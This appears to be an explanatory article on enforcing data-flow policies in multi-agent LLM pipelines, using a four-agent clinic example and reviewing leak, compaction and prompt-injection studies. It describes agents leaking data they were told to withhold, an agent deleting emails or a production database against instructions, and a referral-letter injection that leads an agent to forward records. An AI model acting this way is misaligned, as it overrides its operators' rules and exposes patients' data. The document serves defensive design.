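# Enforcing data-flow policies in multi-agent LLM pipelines: architectural and instruction-based controls, and how they fail

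## What is a data-flow policy, and where in a pipeline can it be enforced?

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database search or an email client, and act on what comes back. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as a loop in which the model keeps calling tools until it has completed a task that the user stated in ordinary language. Developers often split a larger job among several agents that pass work and information to one another, an arrangement called a pipeline. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and delegates parts of it to the others.

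A data-flow policy is a rule on which information may pass from which source to which recipient, and for what use. An ordinary access rule covers only who may open a record, not what happens to the information afterwards. The US security catalogue NIST SP 800-53 makes the same distinction in its control AC-4, which governs where information can travel rather than who may see it (reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings*). In a pipeline, the distinction matters at each step where data is handed over. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an agent that may read a document may still have no authority to send it on.

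### A clinic with four agents

Suppose a clinic handles its appointments through a pipeline of four agents. The intake agent, which is the orchestrator, reads the patient's request, their record and any letter they have uploaded, then assigns work to the other agents. The scheduling agent finds a slot, the insurance agent asks the insurer whether it covers the visit, and the notification agent sends the patient a confirmation. The scheduling agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The insurance agent needs the diagnosis because the insurer will ask for it.

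Written down, the clinic's policy is a short table.

| Source | Recipient | Permitted fields | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Scheduling agent | Name, preferred times | Find a slot |
| Intake agent | Insurance agent | Name, insurance number, diagnosis | Check cover |
| Intake agent | Notification agent | Name, phone number | Address the confirmation |
| Insurance agent | Insurer | Name, insurance number, diagnosis | Check cover |
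| Insurance agent | Scheduling agent | Name, covered or not | Keep or release the slot |
| Scheduling agent | Clinic calendar | Name, appointment time | Hold the slot |
| Scheduling agent | Notification agent | Name, appointment time | Write the confirmation |
| Notification agent | Patient | Name, appointment time | Confirm the visit |

The clinic forbids any flow that the table does not list.

Real clinics in the United States already have to write a policy like this. Under the "minimum necessary" standard in HIPAA, the health-privacy law, each organisation must identify the people or classes of people who need patient information, the categories they need and the conditions of access, according to the health department's guidance, HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*. Standard protocols can govern routine disclosures, while unusual ones need individual review. The largest exception to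 the standard is for health care providers who request information to treat the patient. A fifth agent that prepared notes for the treating doctor could therefore receive the whole record, including the diagnosis.

The table lists senders and recipients, but information has more ways to get from one to the other than a diagram with arrows suggests. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, a benchmark for leaks inside multi-agent systems, distinguish seven channels. In the clinic they would be:

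- the final output, which is the confirmation the patient reads;
- messages between agents, such as the intake agent's request for a slot;
- tool inputs, for example the text that the scheduling agent writes into a calendar entry;
- tool outputs, such as the record that the database returns to the intake agent;
- shared memory, where agents keep notes for one another or for the next visit;
- logs of what each agent did;
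- files, such as a saved summary of the case.

The pipeline can therefore violate the first row of the table even if every message between agents complies with it. This happens if the intake agent saves the diagnosis to shared memory and the scheduling agent loads that memory. A policy may also need different rules for different channels. El Yagoubi and colleagues allow some fields in messages between agents but forbid them in logs and stored files, where the data remains after the task ends.

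### What makes a flow wrong

Security engineers divide the harms into breaches of confidentiality, where information reaches someone not cleared for it, and breaches of integrity, which in data flow means that untrusted information steers decisions. Privacy law adds data minimisation, which limits sharing to what the task needs, even among parties who trust one another. A diagnosis in the scheduling agent's inbox violates data minimisation even if no outsider has seen it. El Yagoubi and colleagues count this as a leak in itself, because each needless copy gives an attacker one more place to find the data later. Someone who treats the whole pipeline as a single trusted system will count fewer leaks, so leak figures for the same software can differ greatly depending on the definition used.

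Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. In the clinic, someone could write into a referral letter a request to forward the patient's record to an outside address. If the letter is uploaded and the intake agent complies, integrity fails first, because the letter has changed what the agent does, and confidentiality fails when the agent sends the record.

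Agents can't do their work if they ignore every instruction found in data. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation, for example, is also meant to change an agent's behaviour. They distinguish harmful injection from useful adaptation by the text's provenance (the record of where it came from) and the size of the change it causes. In their view, even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, because an agent that acts on data must let the data influence its output. A referral letter that falsely claims urgency could therefore lead an agent to move an appointment, even if the letter contains no instructions.

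A list of secret fields cannot express the rule that the same diagnosis may go to the insurance agent but not to the notification agent. The usual theory for such rules is contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of its setting. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004), an article on public surveillance, argues that gathering and passing on information must suit the context and obey that context's norms of distribution. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives a medical example of a norm about content, in which it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a physical condition but not about a salary.

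Later work describes each flow by five parameters, which *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) lists as the sender, the receiver, the subject (whose information it is), the type of information and the transmission principle (the conditions under which the flow is legitimate). According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a flow violates the norms unless all five conform to them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) applies the parameters to a patient who phones a health care provider to book an appointment, and counts medical history as appropriate to share. The clinic's table withholds medical history from the scheduling agent, which has a narrower job than the provider as a whole.

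The table has no column for one of these parameters, the subject. Its source, recipient and permitted fields match three of the others, and purpose covers part of the transmission principle. Read literally, the first row would let the intake agent send the scheduling agent any patient's name, and a program enforcing the table would allow it. The clinic has to add that every row applies only to the patient whose request started the run, a condition that is easy to omit.

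*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that most attempts to turn the theory into software encode fixed norms, taken from legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the researchers' own judgement, whereas real norms shift with roles and circumstances. The clinic's table also encodes fixed norms. This limitation is acceptable for routine bookings, but it makes the table poorly suited to requests nobody foresaw.

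*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points to a second difficulty. It accepts that a developer can limit what an agent sees, but argues that information is often too entangled to separate strictly, and proposes training models to judge what is appropriate to share. For example, a patient might write that any morning will do except Tuesdays, because of dialysis. The field for preferred times then contains the diagnosis. A rule that allows or blocks whole fields would miss this, though a model that understands the sentence might catch it.

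### Four places to put the rule

The clinic can enforce its table in four places, and it can use more than one.

The easiest place to enforce a data-flow policy is in the model's instructions. For example, a developer can write in the intake agent's prompt that it must never send a diagnosis to the scheduling agent. This is an instruction-based control, and it works only if the model follows the instruction.

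The clinic can also inspect each message or tool call before it goes through. This message check may be a simple filter, a second model that reads the text and gives a verdict, or a rule engine, which is a program that compares the message with written rules.

Alternatively, the clinic can remove the scheduling agent's path to the data. If the agent has no tool for reading patient records, and shares no memory with an agent that does, it can't fetch a diagnosis. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, built a version of this for tools using a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and its tools. The proxy leaves forbidden tools off the list the agent receives, then checks again when the agent makes a call, in case the agent names a tool it was never shown.

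The last place to enforce a policy is the data itself. A label recording how secret or how trustworthy a value is can accompany the diagnosis through the pipeline, so that software can check the label wherever data leaves. The insurance agent can then keep using the diagnosis. Christodorescu and colleagues call access control a gate because it can only allow or deny access. The insurance agent needs conditional permission to use the diagnosis for the insurer and for nothing else.

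### Whether the control holds when the model misbehaves

Whether a control still holds when the model does the wrong thing is a better way to divide these options than their location in the pipeline. The model may make an ordinary mistake, or an injected instruction may mislead it. Architectural controls are limits enforced by code outside the model, so they hold whatever the model outputs, while instruction-based controls depend on the model following them and fail when it doesn't.

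Better training doesn't turn an instruction into a deterministic control. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model trained never to do something offers a statistical guarantee that depends on the inputs it meets. A monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets 1% through, and a patient attacker can search for requests that succeed, which makes the average rate nearly irrelevant.

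*Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared two ways of enforcing a data-sharing agreement that required a system for exchanging trade documents to withhold certain fields. The protected fields reached the model in 105 of 105 cases when a prompt stated the duty, and in 0 of 105 when a program compiled the duty into a check on the tool call.

The first figure, 105 of 105, follows from the setup and doesn't measure obedience, because a prompt cannot withhold data from the model reading it. The final answers show whether the models obeyed. In runs with nine model configurations, the prompt-only version put a protected value into the answer in 56 of 219 adversarial cases and 5 of 220 harmless ones. The compiled version never did, and it completed the harmless tasks just as often as the prompt-only version, in 219 of 220 cases. But the compiled check covered only the fields it named,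 so sensitive values outside those fields got through in seven of seven cases, as the dialysis remark would have.

Uppala's experiment found a similar pattern for tools. It gave models 200 tasks in which the most relevant tool was forbidden, with a prompt that listed the permitted tools and ruled out all others. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, still chose a forbidden tool in 11.5% of tasks. Two older open models from 2024 did so in 4.0% and 37.0%. The proxy reduced all three rates to zero because it removed the forbidden tools from the available choices. The prompt-only rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the main test forced the models to pick a tool. The proxy's result is unaffected by that, but it relies on a sound tool registry and accurate identity tokens. Uppala also excludes the case in which an agent delegates to another agent with broader permissions,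 which is common in pipelines.

The word "policy" causes much confusion because its meaning depends on who is using it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, describes four uses: security engineers mean formal access rules, application developers mean constraints on an agent's workflow, AI researchers mean norms of behaviour, and in reinforcement learning the policy is the trained model itself. "Policy-based control" can therefore mean a paragraph in a prompt or a rule engine that no prompt can change. In one of Baracaldo's examples, an orchestrator's prompt includes, under a governance heading, a rule never to share personal data. Although the rule looks like a policy, it is only a request to the model. Baracaldo calls this practice "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions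 to change nothing.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in production agents relied on the model to obey a written prompt, while no academic proposal in its review did. It also found that rules written by end users tend to end up as prompt text, while those written by developers reach deterministic engines.

The clinic's table can be used unchanged as an instruction, by pasting it into the intake agent's prompt, or as an architectural control, by loading it into a rule engine. Baracaldo describes the standard design from conventional security, which stores the rules separately from the application. Suppose the intake agent drafts a message to the scheduling agent containing a name, some preferred times and a diagnosis. An enforcement point, a piece of code on the only route between the two agents, intercepts the draft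 and passes its sender, recipient and fields to a decision point. The decision point looks up the matching row, finds no diagnosis in it and returns "deny", and the enforcement point blocks the message. An argument in the draft for why the diagnosis is needed this time has no effect, because the code only compares field names.

Recent designs for agents follow this pattern. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and puts the monitor entirely outside it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds that the engine should fail closed, so that an error in the checking software blocks the action.

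A message check can be architectural or instruction-based, depending on what computes the verdict. A rule engine that compares fields is architectural. A second model that reads and judges the message is not, wherever it sits in the pipeline, because it too can err or be misled. Writing the policy in a formal notation doesn't make the check architectural if a model interprets that notation at run time. Ordinary English can be a good enough starting point if someone turns it into code before the agents run.

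An engine enforces the policy it is given, which may differ from what the clinic intended. Lee and Lee tried six edits that changed only how sensitive a field was considered, leaving the policy's wording the same. All six changed which requests the policy allowed. If the clinic let one of its agents classify a diagnosis as a scheduling preference, the engine would pass the diagnosis to the scheduling agent every time.

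## How well do agents keep a rule that is only written in their instructions?

Agents break rules like the one in the intake agent's prompt during ordinary work, as well as when attackers mislead them.

### Leaks in ordinary work

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, half of them without any attack, and ran them on five models. In each of the 4,979 valid runs, a single agent and a coordinator that delegated to a worker separately did the same task. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 sensitive fields, but the task needed only three. A run counted as leaking in a channel if any of the other fields appeared there.

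Splitting the work between two agents reduced the share of runs in which forbidden fields reached the final output from 43.2% to 27.2%. But it also added internal channels that leaked more often. Forbidden fields reached the messages between agents in 68.8% of runs and shared memory in 46.7%.

Data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs. In 41.7% of all runs, it leaked only through an internal channel and the final output was clean. A clinic that checked only the confirmation sent to the patient would therefore miss about 60% of the leaking runs (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

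Because the main runs pool different defences, those rates show how much agents share but not how well they follow a written rule. A separate test isolated the effect of a written rule, using a smaller set of scenarios without attacks. A prompt about privacy cut leaks in the final output from 48% to 19%, but leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%. A plausible explanation is that the models treated the final answer as disclosure and a message to another agent as part of the job, but El Yagoubi and colleagues did not test this.

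The leak rates in this smaller test are hard to reconcile with those in the main runs. Here the final output leaked more than the internal channels did, the reverse of the main result. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the high output rate to the choice of scenarios, which called for more disclosure, but that does not explain why the internal rate was so low. The contrast between a large effect on outputs and almost none on internal channels is more informative than either leak rate.

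Some difference between the set-ups other than attacks must explain why El Yagoubi and colleagues found more leakage between agents in their main runs than in their small samples without attacks. In the small samples, four popular frameworks for building pipelines leaked in 28–35% of runs, while the rate in the main runs was 68.8%. The researchers attribute the rise to attacks, but their own breakdown of the main runs gives 69.3% without an attack, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one.

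The results are also dated, because all five models are from 2024. Their leak rates differed widely, and Mistral Large leaked data between agents in 96.2% of runs while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 28.1%. The pipelines had only two agents, and the benchmark's strict definition of a leak raises the rates.

### Newer models, told exactly what to withhold

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) tested stronger models on a harder problem. It used 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each representing a different party and holding private facts that affect the deal, such as a deadline that weakens its position. In one condition, the agents had to work out which facts were sensitive. In the other, the prompt listed the facts they must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing them. GPT-5 read each conversation and judged whether a reader could infer each private fact, in full or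 in part.

| Model | Leaked without explicit instructions | Leaked with explicit instructions | Leaked in full with explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |

In the detailed results of *MAGPIE*, GPT-5's leak rate was 25.0% with explicit instructions not to leak private facts and 35.1% without them. The abstract instead gives 35.1% as the rate with instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7% of its private facts even though the prompt told it not to.

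Most of these leaks were hints. An agent that keeps pressing for a quick agreement reveals that it has a deadline even if it never mentions one, and a negotiator can hardly avoid giving some signal like this. Full disclosures are harder to excuse. Explicit instructions cut them from 10.1% to 5.0% for GPT-5 but barely changed them for Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Improving the wording of a prompt does not always make agents follow a rule more reliably. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts in 100 scenarios where agents from two organisations had to produce something together, such as a joint schedule, while each protected its owner's information. The privacy instructions helped, since removing them lowered the share of runs without a violation by 14.3 percentage points. Keeping them and also asking the agents to reason step by step about privacy did not help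 further, and the share fell by 1.2 points.

More capable models completed far more of the tasks but avoided violations only slightly more often. When GPT-5.1 started the collaboration, 71.3% of runs completed the task and 74.0% had no violations. With Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, the figures were 33.3% and 67.5%. Even with GPT-5.1, only 54.3% of runs completed the task without a violation.

Park and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the worst violations came in an agent's first three turns, which in a pipeline is roughly when the orchestrator hands out the work. All four models they tested scored around half as high on privacy when a rule required them to disguise a value as when it required them to withhold part of their data.

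### The models of late 2026

The most recent evidence is from *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and six other models on 265 workplace tasks. Several users share one system, nobody attacks it, and every task can be solved correctly without revealing anything improper. The benchmark records two kinds of violation. An agent may pass on a detail that should play no part in the task, or a detail may reach a user who is not entitled to it.

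Gupta and colleagues compared a single agent that could see everything with a set of agents that each saw only their own user's data and had to ask one another for the rest. These results are for five of the models under the strongest privacy prompt.

| Model | Improper details passed on, single agent | Improper details passed on, separate agents | Details reaching the wrong user, separate agents | Tasks correct, single / separate agents |
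|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 11.9% | 13.1% | 76.3% / 41.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.8% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 73.7% / 59.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 19.7% | 15.2% | 78.5% / 57.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.1% | 10.4% | 11.9% | 70.4% / 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 83.3% / 71.1% |

The violation rates are somewhat higher than a single run would show, because Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario three times and counted a detail as leaked if it leaked in any run. They also scored what the agent gathered before deciding, rather than its final answer. The norms are open to dispute too, because human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels on what suits the task in only 86.5% of cases, and with its labels on who may see what in 80.6%.

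Some of the improvement with separate agents came from collecting less information overall, rather than from better judgement. The agents collected fewer of the facts they needed as well as fewer of those they didn't, and they got fewer tasks right.

The kind of detail mattered most. As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on personal facts unrelated to the task 0.2% of the time. It passed on private details attached to a useful fact 35.7% of the time, and facts that seemed relevant but should not have affected the decision 42.9% of the time. In one benchmark example, an employee is unavailable from ten to eleven because of a medical appointment, and the scheduler needs the hour but not the reason. The clinic's patient who can't come on Tuesdays because of dialysis presents the same problem, and a current model with a strong privacy prompt still often gets it wrong.

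Giving the agents memory reduced leaks in messages but increased leaks overall. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a mixture of private and shared memory reduced improper details in messages from 9.9% to 6.4%, partly because the agents sent fewer messages. But details now reached the wrong users through the shared store, and the share of restricted details that reached someone not entitled to them rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy prompt.

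### Why agents break a rule they have read

A model receives its instructions, the patient's record and the current request as one stretch of text, called its context. A rule in the instructions can influence the next message only through the same computation that processes the diagnosis. If that influence is too weak, no separate mechanism stops the message. This follows from how the models work, but nobody in these studies measured how many leaks it causes.

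A variant of the *PiSAs* test provides some indirect evidence. Gupta and colleagues marked each private detail as private and also supplied a cleaned version of the useful fact, and violations fell substantially. But somebody had already decided which details were private and what the cleaned version should contain, decisions the agent was supposed to make.

Agents also tend to forward everything they have. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that messages in CrewAI, a framework for building pipelines, carry the full context of the task, and that every agent in MetaGPT, another framework, can read every role's messages. In a sample of 100 scenarios, agents also passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62–86% of cases, depending on the model. Sending too much is the safer mistake for an agent trying to complete a task, because an agent that receives too little information will fail or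 come back with questions.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent receiving a free-text message cannot tell what the sender meant to include from what it should have removed. The receiving agent therefore can't correct the sender's mistake, and the extra information carries over into later messages. The same analysis cites leak rates of roughly 40% when agents summarised meetings with several parties, even though their prompts contained explicit privacy instructions.

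In other cases the job conflicts with the rule. The negotiators in *MAGPIE* could not bargain well without acting on their secrets. At the clinic, the insurance agent has to discuss the diagnosis with the insurer and then tell the scheduling agent only whether the insurer will pay. If the insurer refuses, a helpful explanation of the refusal is likely to mention the condition.

*Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to disclose sensitive facts after seeing other agents do so. This suggests that when one agent breaks a rule against disclosure, other agents with the same rule in their prompts could become more likely to break it.

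### Losing the rule in a summary

In all the tests so far, the agent still had the rule in its input when it broke it. On longer jobs, the rule can disappear. A model can read only so much text at once, so when an agent nears the limit, the software running it replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues without it.

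Wang, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this with an email assistant in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026). They told gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, to suggest messages for deletion but not to delete any until the user told it to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted user only asked it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

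The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions, and in only two of the 25 where the summary kept the rule. When the user restated the rule straight after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The summary may have caused other problems, because in at least one session it also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting emails.

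How often summaries lose rules depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long conversations and found that the compaction methods they tried kept 17% on average. That average includes two methods that don't use a language model to summarize and kept essentially none of the rules. One of them retains only the five latest turns, so it was bound to lose a rule given at the start. GPT-5.4 mini kept from 6.7% to 98% of the rules, depending on the setting. The inserted rules were often unrelated to the surrounding conversation, but retention was also low for 126 constraints that occurred naturally in coding tasks, where no method kept more than 28.6%.

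Constraints seem to survive summarization better in real sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, extracted 269 user-stated constraints from 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, and found 81% of them in the next summary. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what not to do or touch. A data-flow policy is a prohibition, so its chance of being lost in each summary may be closer to one in three than to the overall one in five.

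Salle and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an agent cannot continue without its goal but can continue, incorrectly, without the prohibition. The agent can also recover much of the goal from its own files, while the prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

In a controlled test, agents had three rules against cheating on a programming task. The request for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but Claude Opus 4.6 still dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The losses accumulated because each new summary drew on the previous one. Across models, about one rule was missing after the first summary and almost two after the tenth.

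Salle and colleagues could not connect losing a rule to breaking it. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. An agent already breaking a rule might also have little reason to write it into a summary, so breaking the rule could lead to losing it.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break the rule. None carried out the request while the rule was still in its context. After a single compaction of the context, the models broke the rule in 30% of cases.

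To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1, an open model, broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. A long conversation without a summary also produced no violations, so length alone was not the cause. The quality of the summary mattered more than the model that read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

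The 30% figure depends on how short the software makes its summaries. Chen deliberately used short ones, and cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 raised violations from 7% to 28%. The kind of rule also matters. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 for norms that models learn in training, such as refusing to disclose a customer's social security number. The clinic's ban on sending a diagnosis to its own scheduling agent is probably closer to an organisation-specific rule, because the message would look normal to anyone who hasn't seen the table.

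### Losing the rule between agents

Compaction may never affect the clinic, because booking an appointment rarely fills a model's context. But the intake agent hands over work in every run, and a handover is also a summary. The receiving agent sees only what the intake agent included.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a binding condition, such as a missing authorisation that ought to stop the work, as agents pass it along. When the experimenters supplied the condition directly in a fixed form, every condition survived and no agent took a forbidden action. After several agents in a row had compressed the message, the condition was no longer binding in 97.2% of cases, and agents took the forbidden action in 31.9%. Sometimes the message still mentioned the condition but changed its meaning, so that a missing authorisation became an optional check, or an expired exception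 became a precedent for going ahead.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes two similar results. On a finance benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model lost none of the relevant policy when one agent did all the work, but lost 85% when an orchestrator delegated to others. In a separate study, handover summaries kept the facts but dropped the markers restricting their use. This is especially harmful for a data-flow policy, because the next agent receives a fact, such as a diagnosis, without the restriction on its use. Spelling out the constraints reduced leaks in that study, but a structured format did not reliably do better than plain prose.

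Newer models lose less information when they delegate, at least when it is an ordinary working detail. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examined an orchestrator that delegated programming work, in tests that included Claude Opus 4.8. In 29 of 292 cases (9.9%), the orchestrator had a detail that the task depended on but did not pass it to the agent doing the work. The test did not involve privacy, and its counting method makes 9.9% a lower bound.

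Developers can prevent much of this by keeping the rules out of whatever gets summarised. In Chen's experiment, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), which the software left intact. It raised violations by 50 points when the same rule came from the user and by 45 when it came from stored memory. Copying the rule back into the context after every compaction eliminated violations. Wang and colleagues had a separate program collect the user's constraints and attach them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of the constraints.

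The clinic can do something similar by putting the relevant rows of its table into every agent's system message, instead of relying on the intake agent to pass them on. Each agent will then have the rule but may still not follow it. The rates in *PiSAs* come from agents that had their instructions throughout.

### When someone attacks the rule

An attacker can use a prompt injection, like the one in the referral letter, to give the agent instructions that conflict with the clinic's rule. El Yagoubi and colleagues report that 79.9% of their attacked runs leaked at least one sensitive field. This is weak evidence about the effect of attacks, since most runs without an attack also leaked.

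Model developers have tried to resolve conflicts between instructions by training models to rank them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues (2024) ranked the developer's system message above the user's request, and both above text returned by tools. They generated training examples in which lower-ranked text contained an instruction, and trained the model to follow that instruction if it agreed with the higher-ranked ones and to act as though it had never seen it if it conflicted. The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long since superseded, considerably more resistant to attacks, including kinds that were not in its training.

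A second approach marks the untrusted text instead of changing the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues altered such text throughout, for example by putting a special character between words, so that the model could recognise its origin at any point. On the GPT models of the time, this cut the attack success rate (the share of attacks that achieve their goal) from more than 50% to below 2%.

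Pipelines weaken both methods. If the intake agent paraphrases the referral letter in its request to the scheduling agent, the marks disappear, and the letter's content reaches the scheduling agent with the same authority as an instruction from the orchestrator.

A more general objection is that researchers tested these defences against fixed sets of attacks, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and adjust after each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences, which relied on prompting, training or filtering, using attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

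The best counterargument is that models have improved, and the strongest now resist most attacks in any fixed set. This is supported by a 2026 public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models working as agents. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants invented and refined their own attacks, so these low rates are better evidence than results from a fixed list would be. For a clinic worried about an occasional hostile letter, the difference between 0.5% and 8.5% matters.

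Every model in the competition failed at least once, though, and a per-attempt success rate understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual figure could be higher because attackers learn from their failures, or lower because some tasks may resist everything they try. A clinic that accepts uploads from anyone cannot assume that an attacker will try only once.

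Resisting injection is also a different skill from judging what to share with other agents. In *PiSAs*, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked information with no attacker present because it misjudged what the other agents needed. A model could ignore every malicious instruction in referral letters and still tell the scheduling agent about a patient's dialysis.

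## Can filters and policy checks between agents catch what instructions miss?

How much a message check catches depends on which messages reach it, and on whether the forbidden information takes a form it can recognise.

### Pattern filters

A pattern filter searches text for strings with a known format, such as card numbers, and masks them or blocks the message. It takes little compute and always produces the same result on the same text. Developers usually place it at the end of the pipeline, where the answer goes to the user.

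El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this arrangement in AgentLeak, on the same attack-free scenarios they used for the privacy prompt. An output sanitiser, which cleans only the final answer, cut output leaks from 48% to 1%. Leaks in messages and memory stayed at 31%, because that text never reached the sanitiser. Two of Meta's text-screening models, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, cut output leaks to 6% and 8% respectively, but leaks in messages and memory only fell to 30% and 29%.

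The obvious remedy is to filter data inside the pipeline. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that intercepted messages and memory writes in two frameworks and masked every protected field that the channel was not allowed to carry. In 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents legitimately needed to share data.

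The prototype had an advantage because the benchmark lists every protected field and the channels that may carry it. The clinic could draw up a similar list from its patient database, but not for what patients type into a free-text box, where a filter has to recognise sensitive information from the text alone.

### A second model as judge

El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several ways of recognising leaks on 1,000 passages from recorded runs.

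| Detector | Leaks found | False alarms on clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 8% | 0.0% |
| Patterns and entity recognition | 18% | 0.2% |
| Model judge only | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The 8% figure understates what patterns can do, because these patterns searched only for marker strings the researchers had planted in the data. The 18% figure is closer to what an ordinary filter would catch. That filter also searched for social security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes, and used entity recognition to pick out names and similar items. It still missed 82% of leaks, mainly because agents rephrase what they disclose. For example, one agent wrote that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code.

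This result is hard to reconcile with the output sanitiser's near-perfect score. The sanitiser probably scored so well because, like the prototype, it was given the values to look for.

A model can recognise a paraphrase. The judge here, a small open model from 2024, scored how closely a passage matched protected information and reported a leak when the score exceeded a set threshold. Lowering the threshold caught more leaks but also flagged more clean passages. On 200 hand-labelled passages, the most sensitive setting missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of clean passages, while the least sensitive missed 21.3% and flagged 1.2%.

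The full pipeline's false-alarm rate of 4.8% is lower than the 6.2% reported for the judge alone, but the difference probably doesn't come from combining the methods. If an alarm from any detector counts, adding detectors to the judge cannot reduce its false alarms. El Yagoubi and colleagues also give 4.8% as the rate for the judge alone.

Even if both rates for the full pipeline are right, they apply to a single passage, and a pipeline sends many messages. If ten messages each contain a leak and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.934¹⁰, or about 49%. For ten clean messages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%. Real errors probably cluster, because a judge that misses one way of hinting at a diagnosis will tend to miss it again. Clustering makes a run without errors more likely than these figures imply, but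 a phrasing that gets through once may then get through every time.

False alarms become a larger problem when leaks are rare. If 10 messages in 1,000 contain a leak, the detector catches about nine of them and flags about 48 of the 990 clean ones. Roughly five out of six flagged messages would be clean.

These detectors audited completed runs. A live judge would have to hold each message while checking it, and every false alarm would interrupt a booking.

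Newer models may be better judges, but they would have to spot private details attached to useful facts. GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to do this as an agent in *PiSAs*, though a model whose only task is judging might do it more reliably.

### Rules for tool calls

Tool calls are easier to check than prose. A call names a tool and gives a value for each of its arguments, such as the recipient of a message, so ordinary code can compare it with written rules. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a rule engine that checks an agent's calls before they reach its tools.

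Each Progent rule specifies whether it allows or forbids a call, which tool it covers, what conditions the arguments must meet, and what happens if the engine refuses the call. The engine can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

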